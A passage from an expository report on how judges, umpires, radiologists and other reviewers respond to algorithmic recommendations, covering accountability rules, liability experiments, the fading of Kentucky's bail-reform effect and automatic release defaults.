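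The officials were not following a recommendation, since they made each call before seeing the machine's answer. Their case therefore isolates another pressure on reviewers, the prospect of being publicly wrong. Hawk-Eye recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players were allowed to challenge calls, so Almog and colleagues could compare the officials' mistakes in 109 matches without challenges and 589 with them.

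Officials began to call more of the closest balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

Almog and colleagues think the officials were avoiding the more embarrassing correction, that of a mistaken "out" call. If the screen shows that a ball called in was really out, the point is normally over and the challenger wins it. A mistaken "out" call has already interrupted the rally, so the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or have it replayed, which can start another argument. On balls within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 34% of mistaken "in" calls but only 22% of mistaken "out" calls. These rates support the explanation, because officials moved towards the mistake that players were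 more likely to expose, which makes sense only if they cared about what followed a reversal as well as how often it happened.

The officials showed no overall loss of accuracy when a machine could correct their calls. For balls within 100 mm of the line, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with challenges, with a standard error of 0.8, so it may not have changed. However, their error rate rose by about 7 points on serves that landed within 20 mm of the line.

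Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random, and most matches without it took place earlier. When Almog and colleagues used only tournaments observed both with and without Hawk-Eye, the shift towards "in" calls shrank by about a third and was no longer statistically significant. Changes during matches offer some further support. After Hawk-Eye publicly overturned a call, officials made fewer close calls of that kind, and they adjusted more after a mistaken "out" call than after a mistaken "in" call.

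Like these officials, bail judges before an election moved towards the mistake that would cause them less trouble, which for a judge is unnecessary detention. But judges get much more one-sided feedback. Hawk-Eye can expose a mistake in either direction within seconds, while publicity in bail cases exposes mistaken releases and almost never mistaken detentions.

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026, letting players challenge an umpire's judgment of whether a pitch had passed through the strike zone. This is the area over home plate in which a pitch counts against a batter who does not swing. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed 8,447 challenges, of which 54% succeeded. Umpires had tended to call strikes on pitches slightly outside the machine's zone, but in 2026 their calls moved much closer to the machine's boundary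 than the trend of earlier seasons would predict.

Before 2026, umpires called strikes on 42% of the most common type of fastball when it passed just outside the zone. In 2026 this fell to 25%, while the share of these pitches just inside the zone that they wrongly called balls stayed at about 15%. Umpires had also given batters with several All-Star selections a smaller strike zone than other batters, and that advantage shrank.

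Here public correction seems to have brought umpires closer to the machine's standard with little increase in errors of the opposite kind, except on changeups. But the league introduced a new definition of the strike zone in the same season, so some of the earlier "errors" were mistakes only under a rule that did not yet exist. Umpires may have been adapting to the new definition more than to the threat of a challenge.

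Umpires' reactions to individual challenges are easier to separate from the effects of the new rule. After the machine changed a ball to a strike, umpires called a slightly larger strike zone on that edge for the rest of the game. They seemed to shrink the zone after the machine changed a strike to a ball, but that could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues detected neither adjustment at the start of an umpire's next game, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small one.

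## Written reasons, supervisors and legal liability

Elections put pressure on judges only once every few years, and most reviewers never face voters. An employer can apply pressure in every case by asking for a written reason, sending decisions to a supervisor or auditing them later. People harmed by a decision may also sue. Psychologists have studied the effects of having to answer for a decision since at least the early 1980s, mostly without any machine involved. They find that it makes people think harder only under certain conditions, and that it can otherwise lead them to say what their audience wants to hear.

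### What makes accountable people think harder

The standard review of this research is *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999). According to the summary of that review in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), accountability usually helps most when people learn about it before they decide and don't know what their audience thinks.

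It matters when people learn that they will have to explain a decision, because once they have made it they have a position to defend and are no longer free to simply choose differently. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, which summarises a 1985 paper by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, describes how people who must answer for a decision that turned out badly try to justify it and may persist with a failing plan. Fox and Staw found such persistence most often among decision-makers who had little job security and faced a sceptical board.

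A reviewer who fills in the same form every day knows before each decision that they will have to give a reason, but after months of approving a tool's advice, they also have a record to defend. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that accountability helps only if people feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

People who know the views of the person they answer to can save effort by adopting them. Psych Safety summarizes research in which people who answered to someone with known views did not think in more complex ways. Those who did not know that person's views kept their own position but thought about it more carefully, trying to anticipate objections.

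Wilkins points out that the views of real audiences, such as managers and voters, are usually known. A reviewer whose employer has just paid for an AI system can guess that the employer wants people to use it. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, similarly suggest that managers may expect their superiors to value an algorithm's advice. Such a manager could follow the algorithm because doing so is easy to defend, even without believing that it is right.

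It also matters whether reviewers must answer for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Earlier research mostly favoured process accountability, but later work has found advantages and drawbacks in both. Outcome accountability has an extra drawback in bail hearings, where only mistaken releases become visible, so a judge could have a perfect record by detaining everyone. Process accountability avoids this, but it can reward a reviewer for completing the required steps without thinking about them.

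Tetlock concludes in the interview that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) considers how to prevent failures like the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. It calls accountability "no panacea" and recommends testing any new scheme in controlled field trials.

### Students and pilots with an automated monitor

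Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) extended this research to automation, using simulated flights in which a computer aid helped people monitor their instruments. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on related experiments, describes a similar task. Eighty students had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press buttons when their aircraft passed certain points on a map or a gauge went into the red.

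Half the students had an aid that prompted them to act. It gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and six other times it gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or map. Skitka had told the students that the aid was fallible and the other instruments were always accurate.

An *omission error* means missing a problem because the aid did not point it out. A *commission error* means following a wrong instruction despite better information. On average, students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six events it failed to flag, compared with 0.2 for students without it. They also followed 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, and all but one student followed at least one. Yet they responded correctly to more events overall, 89 out of 100 compared with 84, because the aid was usually right. A good remedy would reduce both kinds of error without making people ignore the aid.

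In the 2000 experiment, participants had to justify their strategies and results. They made fewer errors of both kinds and performed better overall, according to Cummings (2006) in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*. They improved when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Neither requirement rewarded them for following the aid, but a manager who wants staff to use a new system might reward them for following it.

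Professional pilots responded differently from the students. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerized aircraft fly simulated scenarios. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect, perhaps because they already feel so responsible for a flight that an experimenter can add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation did check it more often and make fewer errors. But this is only a correlation, since careful people may both feel more accountable and check more. Judges and doctors are more like the pilots than the students, so a new demand for explanations may change their behaviour less than the student experiment suggests.

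*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* gives some further support for the effect on students. Participants did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those who weren't held accountable made more errors with the less reliable aid, but those who were held accountable did not. Selective compliance would produce this pattern, but the study needs repeating because it divided only 52 people among four conditions.

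By 2019 Wilkins could find only two published experiments on accountability and automation. He ran a third, in which 40 people played a computer game with an automated partner. He told half that he would interview them afterwards and the other half that he was not collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of 11 measures, including the player's score. They did not differ significantly on how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was his check on whether the promised interview had made them feel accountable. Telling the second group that he was not collecting data may also have given them less reason to try.

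*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment with 180 participants in which changing the incentives reduced over-reliance on AI advice and improved final decisions. It attributes over-reliance partly to badly designed incentives. For example, someone paid for correct answers can earn almost as much by copying a tool that is usually right as by checking it. The design of the incentives may matter, since Shaw and Nave's did not remove the harm from wrong answers.

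Having to explain a decision to someone is different from being offered a reward. A registered experiment, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, tests accountability more directly by varying how far participants are accountable for the AI's errors when they forecast demand for a product. It is due to run until December 2027.

### When only overrides need a reason

Some organizations, including Kentucky's courts and the immigration agency ICE, have asked for a reason only when the reviewer rejects the recommendation. This saves time in the many cases where reviewer and tool agree, but it also makes agreeing less work than disagreeing.

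Suppose a reviewer has to choose between two actions and thinks there is a probability q that the recommended one is wrong. Overriding is then right with probability q, and following is right with probability 1 − q. Let v be how much the reviewer values a correct decision, and c the time and trouble of explaining an override. Overriding is worthwhile when

(2q − 1) × v > c, which means when q > ½ + c ÷ 2v

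If overriding adds no burden (c = 0), the reviewer overrides the recommendation whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. If c is a fifth of v, the reviewer must be at least 60% sure that the recommendation is wrong before overriding it. If c is half of v, the threshold is 75%, so a reviewer who is 70% sure that the recommendation is wrong will still follow it.

The rule also gives reviewers less reason to look for mistakes. Suppose the tool is wrong in 10% of cases and a careful check always reveals the error. If v is 1 and overrides need no explanation, checking gains the reviewer an average of 0.10 per case. If each override brings extra work that the reviewer counts as a loss of 0.5, the average gain falls to 0.05. A check that takes effort the reviewer counts as a loss of 0.07 would then be worth doing only if overrides needed no explanation.

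Requiring reasons only for overrides can still improve decisions if reviewers often override good advice on a weak hunch. Explaining an override takes effort, so the rule first discourages the overrides reviewers are least confident about. But it will also deter some correct overrides, and confident reviewers can still be wrong.

In this model, requiring equally demanding reasons for agreement and disagreement returns the threshold to 50%, because c then applies to both choices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reasons for both and auditing a sample of agreements. In practice, "I agree with the assessment" takes less effort to write than an objection, so a rule that requires reasons for both may still favour agreement. A language model could widen this gap by writing a fluent justification for its own advice, which the reviewer only has to paste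 into the form.

An organization can also discourage overrides without any rule about reasons. If it judges staff by how many cases they close, and overriding a recommendation takes longer than accepting it, each override hurts their measured performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also warns about this kind of harm to reviewers' careers.

The effect of such rules is hard to isolate in real courts and agencies because they often take effect alongside other changes. Kentucky's judges, for example, had to start explaining departures from the recommendations on the same day the recommendations began. Albright's estimate of the recommendations' effect therefore includes any effect of this duty, though the duty was light.

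Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval for some overrides, but they still followed wrong scores less often than correct ones. They might have rejected more of the wrong scores if they hadn't needed approval.

### Supervisors with known preferences

The consequences of an override for the reviewer also depend on what the supervisor wants. ICE officers had to give reasons for overriding advice to release or to detain, yet they rejected most advice to release and almost none to detain, so paperwork alone cannot explain the difference.

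Their supervisors' preference for detention explains the pattern of overrides better. Officers could expect their supervisor to approve if they overrode a release recommendation, but to override a detention recommendation they had to write a reason the supervisor probably would not like. Tetlock found similar conformity among people who knew their audience's views.

Judges in Washington State exceeded the sentencing guidelines more often as elections approached. They seem to have worried more about voters than about having to satisfy an appeal court, so a duty to explain does not always increase compliance. It tends to move decisions towards what the audience that matters most to the decision-maker wants, which may not be what the tool recommends.

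Supervision can also weaken a reviewer's sense of responsibility. Cummings cites research on social loafing, the tendency of people to work less hard in a group than alone, and suggests that people may treat a computer as another member of the group. A reviewer might then rely on the supervisor to catch mistakes, while the supervisor assumes the reviewer and the computer have already caught them. Cummings proposes involving as few people as possible in each decision, but notes researchers understand little about how people share moral responsibility with a computer.

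### Mock jurors and radiologists

Doctors may have to justify a decision in court years after making it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study by Brown's Michael Bernstein and his colleagues, who asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in invented lawsuits against a radiologist, a doctor who interprets scans. In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after treatment came too late.

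The researchers randomly varied what the jurors read about AI. Some read that an AI system had also missed the abnormality, and others that the system had found it. Some were also told how often the system made mistakes. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which sells such software, gives the result for jurors who read that half of the system's alarms were false. The other figures for the brain-bleed case come from the university.

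| What jurors read about the AI system | Share holding the radiologist liable |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, with its error rate given | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| It found the bleed, but half of its alarms were false | 49% |

Jurors were much harsher towards a radiologist who had rejected a correct AI warning. The chest case followed the same pattern. AZmed reports that 79% of jurors held the radiologist liable when the AI had found the abnormality, compared with 64% when the AI had missed it.

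The radiologist gained little protection when an AI system also missed the bleed. The difference between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance, given the number of people in each condition. Jurors became clearly more lenient only when they also learned the system's error rate. Bernstein thinks people otherwise assume AI is perfect. That explanation fits the cases where the AI found the bleed, but when it missed the bleed, jurors could already see that it made mistakes. Those who learned its error rate may have concluded instead that the bleed was hard to see.

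Bernstein and others then tested whether the order of work matters. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the case, in which a patient suffered permanent brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed that AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read the scan before the AI's warning and again after it, and found no bleeding either time.

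AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, an article on a radiology news site, reports that 74.7% of the mock jurors who read about the single reading sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% of those who read about the double reading. There were 282 jurors in total. If the two groups were similar in size, the 22-point gap is almost four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The 52.9% is close to the 56% who sided with the patient when the radiologist didn't use AI, although the 56% comes from the earlier experiment.

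The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, and the patient suffered the same injury, so jurors must have been judging the process. They gave the radiologist credit for forming an independent opinion and then reconsidering it. But a hospital could adopt double reading for its legal benefits without improving diagnoses. In the heart-sound trial, answering before seeing the advice did not improve accuracy, and the radiologist in this case looked twice and still missed the bleed. According to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, nobody knows whether double reading reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

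### Which way fear of liability pushes

Rejecting a warning becomes riskier for a doctor who fears lawsuits. In the earlier model of blame, a radiologist would dismiss a suspicious mark when p × m is less than d, where p is the chance that the mark is a bleed, m is the penalty for missing one, and d is the burden of investigating further. If m were entirely legal liability, an increase from 56% to 73% (AZmed's more exact figure) would raise m by about 30%. A radiologist who used to dismiss marks with less than a 10% chance of being a bleed would now dismiss only those below 7.7%.

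An all-clear from the AI creates no similar pressure to agree. If a radiologist suspects a bleed and orders another scan that finds none, the patient has lost some time and money but has no missed diagnosis to sue over. If the radiologist accepts the all-clear and it is wrong, half the jurors would still hold the radiologist liable. Fear of liability should therefore increase compliance mainly when the AI recommends further investigation.

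Bail judges face similarly one-sided pressure, but Kentucky's recommendations may have protected them somewhat when they made lenient decisions, because legislators could share the blame. The jurors gave radiologists little credit for agreeing with an AI system that was wrong. The radiologist still had a duty to examine the scan when the software found nothing abnormal.

The pressure could be different when acting on a false alarm is dangerous. The jurors considered only missed diagnoses, not cases such as a patient injured by an unnecessary operation that an AI system had recommended. They also read short descriptions, whereas a real jury hears from expert witnesses and discusses the case before reaching a verdict. A juror's reaction affects medical practice only if doctors expect it and change what they do, and these experiments did not measure whether doctors do.

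Doctors have less to fear from overriding an AI system if they can show how often it raises false alarms. When jurors learned that half of the alarms were false, findings of liability for rejecting a correct alarm fell from 73% to 49%, below the 56% for a radiologist who had no AI. Hospitals can give doctors this defence by recording their system's errors. Without those records, a doctor may face jurors who assume the system is nearly always right.

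## Whether compliance lasts

An employer that demands written reasons, or a hospital that fears lawsuits, may within weeks change how people respond to a tool. But most tools stay in use for years, and over that time reviewers can return to working as they did before, so that the tool's good recommendations no longer affect decisions. They can also get used to accepting its output and stop checking it, so that its bad recommendations get through.

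These problems need opposite remedies. Reminders and a duty to explain overrides work against old habits, but they give a reviewer who has stopped checking one more reason not to start again. An organization that tracks only the overall compliance rate may notice neither problem. Suppose a tool chooses between two actions and is wrong in 10% of cases. With the invented figures below, the compliance rate stays the same while the share of correct decisions falls from 78% to 69%:

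| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 80% | 75% |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 40% | 85% |
| Overall compliance rate | 76% | 76% |

### Kentucky from 2011 to 2016

Kentucky's judges received the same kind of recommendation against money bail for years, so their decisions show how they responded once it was no longer new. Albright's study of the 2011 law covers only its first two years. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, which used data on more than a million criminal cases, found that the law changed bail-setting significantly, but that the changes eroded as judges returned to their previous habits.

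In the months after the law, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept. Albright estimated a rise of about 15 points, but only among low- and moderate-risk defendants, who made up about 90% of cases. If the share didn't change among the rest, the overall rise would be about 13.5 points, so the two estimates of the initial effect are close.

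By the beginning of 2016 more than half of the rise had disappeared, leaving less than 6.5 points. If the effect shrank by the same proportion every year, the number of points left after t years would be

13 × (½)^(t ÷ h)

where h is the half-life, the time it takes the effect to halve. About four and a half years passed between June 2011 and the start of 2016, and less than half of the effect remained, so the half-life was at most about four and a half years. Even at that maximum, 9.6 of the 13 points would have remained after two years. An evaluation with two years of data could easily have concluded that the law had changed judges' behaviour for good.

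This calculation assumes that compliance began to fall at once, fell at a constant proportional rate and would eventually have reached zero. Judges might instead have complied steadily for three years and then changed quickly, or fallen back to a lower level, such as 5 points, and stayed there. One starting figure and one upper limit are not enough to tell these possibilities apart.

The American Constitution Society brief reported that under the law, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by only 4 points out of a possible 37. So judges who returned to money bail were undoing a large change in the terms of release but only a small change in how many defendants were released.

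### Why the effect faded

Turnover is one possible explanation. Judges who took office after the law was introduced in 2011 may have felt less bound by it. But Stevenson told The Intercept that judges were "going back to their prior ways", and new judges had no previous habits to return to, though they could have learned the old customs from colleagues. Researchers would have to follow the same judges from 2011 to 2016 to find out how much turnover mattered.

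The statute remained in force and its later text explicitly mentions the risk assessment, so the written rules did not weaken. But judges may have learned how little the rules demanded. A few words to the pretrial officer were enough to justify an override, and a judge who overrode many recommendations in the first year without consequence had little reason to override fewer in the second. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, a study of sentencing in Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) conclude that risk assessment is unlikely to be an effective way to carry out reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from the recommended action. *Judging Risk*, a law review article, similarly argues that risk tools will not succeed in addressing mass incarceration unless judges and lawmakers regulate how courts use them.

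Kentucky also changed its tool partway through this period. By July 2014 pretrial officers were scoring defendants with the Public Safety Assessment, which has two six-point scores that total between 2 and 12. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, reports that about 75% of cases had totals below 8, which seems to correspond to low or moderate risk. If so, the share of defendants who qualified for a lenient recommendation had fallen from about 90% to 75%. If judges had kept treating those who qualified the same way, the overall effect would have dropped from 13.5 points to about 11. The new tool could therefore explain some of the decline, but well under half of it.

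Bad experiences with released defendants may have mattered more. Stevenson found that missed court dates and pretrial crime both increased after the law. Albright estimated that when a later Kentucky programme spared people money bail, 12% of those who would otherwise have come to court missed a date. At that rate, a judge who waived money bail for 15 more defendants in every hundred would see up to two more missed court dates. The judge would also see defendants who had to pay return to court, but could not know whether they would have returned without paying.

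This feedback was one-sided and accumulated slowly, so it could explain a gradual retreat from lenient decisions better than a rule change on a single date could. Tennis officials and baseball umpires adjusted their calls after a machine publicly corrected them, and judges may respond similarly to a missed court date, but nobody has shown that judges in Kentucky did. A researcher could check by comparing a judge's decisions just before and just after the rearrest of a defendant whom that judge had released on lenient terms.

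Judges may also have lost some of their protection from blame. In 2011 a judge could point to a law that legislators had just passed and newspapers had just covered. Judges could still cite the law in 2015, but fewer people outside the courts would have remembered it. In the reversal after the 2017 bail judges' election, by contrast, the pressure itself ended on a known date.

### Virginia's sentencing tool

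In Virginia, too, judges seem to have used a risk tool less over time. The share of eligible nonviolent offenders they diverted from prison or jail hardly changed after the tool was introduced, but this does not mean they ignored its scores.

Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders whose scores were just above or just below the cutoff at which the recommendation changed. Those who barely qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sentences fell for people with low scores and rose for people with high ones, which left the average unchanged.

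Over time the scores appeared to influence sentences less, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges did not find the scores useful. One reason could be that the tool gave young people high scores because they reoffend more often, while judges traditionally regard youth as a reason for leniency. Full compliance would have increased young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but the actual increase was 4 points.

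That conflict existed from the first day, so it better explains why compliance was limited than why it fell. It could explain a decline if judges only gradually learned what produced a high score. A judge who has seen twenty high scores for 19-year-old defendants may start to treat the score as a restatement of the defendant's age, which the judge already knows.

The scores also predicted reoffending only weakly. Stevenson and Doleac tried to build a better tool from the same data, and even under ideal conditions its predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Such a score can still sort people into groups with different average risks, but a judge would need to see a great many cases to notice that it was helping. Judges who received no statistics on their past decisions could hardly have noticed this.

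If the scores had mainly protected judges from blame, judges would have had a reason to keep using them whether or not they were informative. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a second Virginia tool, for sex offenders, gave judges this protection. The tool could only authorize longer sentences than the guidelines normally allowed, yet average sentences fell after its introduction, perhaps because a low score made judges feel safer being lenient. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender whom political advertisements made infamous in the 1980s. They report the decline in use for the courts' risk scores as a whole and do not show that protection from blame made judges use any of them for longer.

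The declines in Kentucky and Virginia may call for different responses. Kentucky's judges probably returned to money bail partly because they could see the harm done by leniency but not the harm done by strictness. Showing them how many low-risk defendants came back to court without paying bail could help correct that. In Virginia, more information about results might have confirmed judges' view that the score was not very informative, and pressing them to follow it would have meant jailing more young people.

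### When reviewers stop checking

Growing reliance is harder to document than a return to old habits, because a falling override rate can also mean that reviewers have learned when the tool is right. American immigration officers, for example, disagreed with their program about half as often at the end of 2013 as a year earlier, although the program had not changed. The override rate alone cannot show whether they had learned to trust it for good reasons, given up arguing with supervisors, or stopped reading.

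A simple calculation shows how sensible learning can turn into neglect. Suppose a reviewer starts with no idea how often a tool is wrong and counts the errors that turn up. A standard formula for this situation, the rule of succession, puts the estimated error rate after n cases without an error at

1 ÷ (n + 2)

Suppose also that catching an error is worth 1 to the reviewer and that each check takes effort equivalent to 0.02. Checking is then worthwhile only while the estimated error rate is above 2%. After 48 cases without an error, the estimate falls to 2%, so the reviewer stops checking.

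If the tool's real error rate were 1 in 30, checking would still be worth the effort, but the chance of seeing no errors in 48 cases would be (29/30)^48, or about 20%. About one reviewer in five would therefore stop checking too soon by chance. Reviewers who stop checking stop finding errors, so they never correct their estimate of the error rate. They also won't notice if the tool gets worse later, as the heart-sound program did.

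Judges who go back to old habits can get stuck in much the same way, because once they settle on one answer they stop seeing evidence for another. A judge who has returned to demanding money bail has few chances to learn that defendants would have come back to court without it.

Reviewers who no longer look at each case will tend to give whichever answer is usually right, even if that means rejecting the AI's recommendation. For many hospital alarms, that answer is to do nothing. Suppose that 2 of every 100 patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and that an alarm goes off for both of them and for 8 of the other 98. A nurse who dismissed every alarm would be right about 8 of the 10 alarms but would miss both cases of sepsis. *Alert fatigue* is the habit of disregarding warnings after receiving too many unhelpful ones. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with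 Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) reports a 2021 finding by Wong and colleagues that even a small number of bad sepsis predictions could cause alert fatigue in clinicians.

Users of AI agents are in the opposite position. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks on a computer, and it may ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. If nearly all of these requests are harmless, a user who approves every one will nearly always be right. The user may also see dozens of requests in an afternoon, whereas the bail judges in the 2017 election study each heard about 200 cases a year. By the calculation above, such a user could stop checking on the first day. A high approval rate would not prove that the user had stopped checking, since a careful user should also approve most harmless requests. It would be more informative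 to measure how often users stop harmful requests, and whether they do so less often after months of use.

Overwork can make reviewers more or less likely to follow an AI's recommendations. According to Raji and Liu, some researchers find that people with limited capacity respond to fewer alarms, while others find that they accept the computer's advice to avoid making a difficult decision themselves. VioGén fits the second pattern, because Spanish police officers reportedly raised fewer of its ratings when they felt overworked.

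### A model in which exposure changes the response

Most researchers treat a judge's willingness to follow a tool as a fixed trait. Raji and Liu's model instead lets it depend on what the judge has already seen. Each judge has a decision they would make without advice. When the tool recommends something else, the judge switches to the recommendation with probability J, which is a measure of responsiveness. In the simplest form of the model, J takes one of three forms:

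- **Exposure:** J = b + a × (share of earlier cases in which the judge saw the tool's advice)
- **Limited capacity:** J = b − a × (share of earlier cases in which the judge saw a high-risk warning)
- **Low trust:** J = b − a × (share of earlier cases in which the judge saw advice that proved wrong)

Here b is the judge's starting responsiveness and a is how strongly experience changes it. Suppose b is 0.5 and a is 0.4. In the exposure version, a judge who sees advice in half of all cases follows 70% of the recommendations they would otherwise have disagreed with, and a judge who sees advice in every case follows 90%. The reasoning is that people like to decide consistently, so they build a routine around information that is always available and pay less attention to information that is only sometimes available.

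In the limited-capacity version, a judge who always has the tool and sees warnings in 10% of cases has a J of 0.46. Lowering the cut-off so that half of all cases produce a warning reduces J to 0.30. Warning about more people would therefore make each warning less effective. In the low-trust version, J is also 0.46 for a tool that is visibly wrong in 10% of cases and 0.30 for one that is visibly wrong in 50%. Raji and Liu acknowledge that this version applies only where reviewers find out what happened. A judge who detains someone cannot learn whether the prediction was right.

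The model implies that trials such as the one in Dane County, where a single judge saw the printout in half of cases, can underestimate the effect of using a tool in every case. Suppose the tool would move 20% of decisions in one direction if judges always followed it. With the figures above, a trial that gives each judge advice half the time would measure an effect of 0.7 × 20, or 14 percentage points. If the court then adopted the tool for every case, the effect would be 0.9 × 20, or 18 points. Under the limited-capacity version, the trial would overestimate the effect, because judges would see twice as many warnings once the tool was in full use.

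Researchers could avoid this by randomly assigning some judges to see the tool in every case and others to see it in none. Imai and colleagues had tested whether advice in one case affected the next in the Dane County data, and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that this test reshuffled the order of the cases but didn't change the share of cases with a printout, so it could not have detected an effect of that share.

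Raji and Liu tested their ideas by simulation. They divided the Dane County cases among two or three imaginary judges who behaved according to the model. Changing how the printouts were distributed altered the measured effect by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The simulation shows how badly a trial could mislead if the model were correct, but it can't show whether real judges behave this way.

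Kentucky provides rough evidence against the exposure version. From June 2011, judges' exposure rose to its maximum and stayed there. If the exposure version were right, their responsiveness should also have risen and stayed high, but more than half of the effect disappeared.

The low-trust version fits the direction of the change but not its timing. J depends on an average over all earlier cases, which changes less as cases accumulate. For a judge with 200 cases a year, the average would be nearly constant after a year or two unless the tool began to make more errors. A longer decline would need another explanation, such as judges remembering their worst cases much better than the rest. The exposure version may still describe the first weeks with a new tool, or settings where no one-sided pressure works against it.

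### Release without a judge

Kentucky later changed bail decisions without relying on judges to follow advice. In September 2013 a few counties began a programme called Administrative Release, and in January 2017 it became mandatory across the state. If a case meets set conditions, court staff release the person without asking a judge. The person is released on recognizance, which means they owe no money, either in advance or as a penalty for missing court.

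Under the January 2017 rules, a case had to come from an ordinary arrest rather than, for example, a warrant for missing court. All the charges had to be on a list of non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours, such as shoplifting or driving without insurance, and the risk score had to be below 8. About 21% of cases met all three conditions. The policy's designers made the recommended action the default for these cases, so it happens unless a rule or a person intervenes. No reviewer receives a recommendation, so these cases have no compliance rate.

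Albright compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the programme began in each of 99 counties. Before it began, judges released 19.8% of eligible defendants on recognizance. The programme raised that share by 50.5 percentage points. In the counties that joined in January 2017, the share rose from about 20% to about 90%. It did not reach 100% mainly because Albright had to infer which cases qualified from court records, which do not show, for example, when a judge had already set bail in an arrest warrant. She found no sign that police or pretrial officers had begun to classify cases differently to get around the rule.

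By comparison, a reform that left the decision to officials' discretion raised release on recognizance by 11 points, according to a study by Ouss and Stevenson that Albright cites. The effect of the programme Albright studied also grew during the first year, whereas the effect of Kentucky's earlier recommendation had weakened over time. Court staff told her that the early counties had needed time to run the programme properly. In the counties that joined in 2017, after staff had standardized the process, the full effect appeared immediately.

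About a hundred counties adopted the programme before they had to, which is surprising because judges had seldom released the same kind of defendant on recognizance. Judges may have objected less to the release than to ordering it themselves. When someone released under a rule commits a crime, no judge has made a visible mistake. Judges would also have liked the time they saved by no longer taking a phone call about every shoplifter.

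Official figures suggest that the programme has lasted. Christopher, Rowe and Sturtevant (2024), in *Pretrial Release Outcomes FY 2023-2024 Statewide*, count 28,111 administrative releases among the 151,111 district court cases in which custody ended in the year to June 2023, or 19%. The following year there were 14,628 among 84,741, or 17%. The shares are a safer guide than the counts because the total number of cases nearly halved. The shares do not measure whether staff followed the rule, because the figures do not show how many people were eligible.

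The programme was still releasing people in 2026 under a new name, the Pre-Arraignment Release Protocol, which replaced the earlier rules in January 2024. Darcy explains in *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (2026) that staff must determine whether each defendant qualifies and call a judge only about those who do not. The Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* page also describes release without presentation to a judge.

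### A changed default compared with repeated advice

The recommendation of 2011 reached judges afresh in every eligible case, so they had heard it many hundreds of times by the time its effect had halved. The default needed no repetition. But it applied to far fewer people, and on the measure that the two reforms share, it was not the larger change:

| | Recommendation of 2011 | Administrative release |
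|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A judge, free to override | Court staff applying a rule |
| Share of cases covered | About 90% | About 21% |
| Rise in release without money bail, covered cases | About 15 points | About 21 points |
| The same rise spread over all cases | About 13 points | About 4 points |
| What happened later | More than half gone by early 2016 | Still in force in 2026, with new eligibility rules |

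The fourth row is the share of cases covered multiplied by the rise in release without money bail among those cases. The rise for administrative release is 21 points here rather than 50 because judges had often released eligible people on a promise to pay only if they missed court, which also counts as release without money bail. If the recommendation's effect kept halving at least every four and a half years, it would have fallen below 4 points by about the end of 2018. The default would then have had the larger effect, even though it covered less than a quarter as many cases.

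The comparison favours the default in one respect, because the programme covered only low-risk people charged with minor offences. A legislature would be much less willing to order automatic release for everyone a tool rated moderate risk, including people charged with violent felonies. Under the default, nobody considers whether a particular shoplifter has a reason to flee, and missed court dates rose by 3.3 points, an increase that overrides might have prevented. Kentucky gave up case-by-case checking entirely for a group of defendants in which mistakes would usually be minor.

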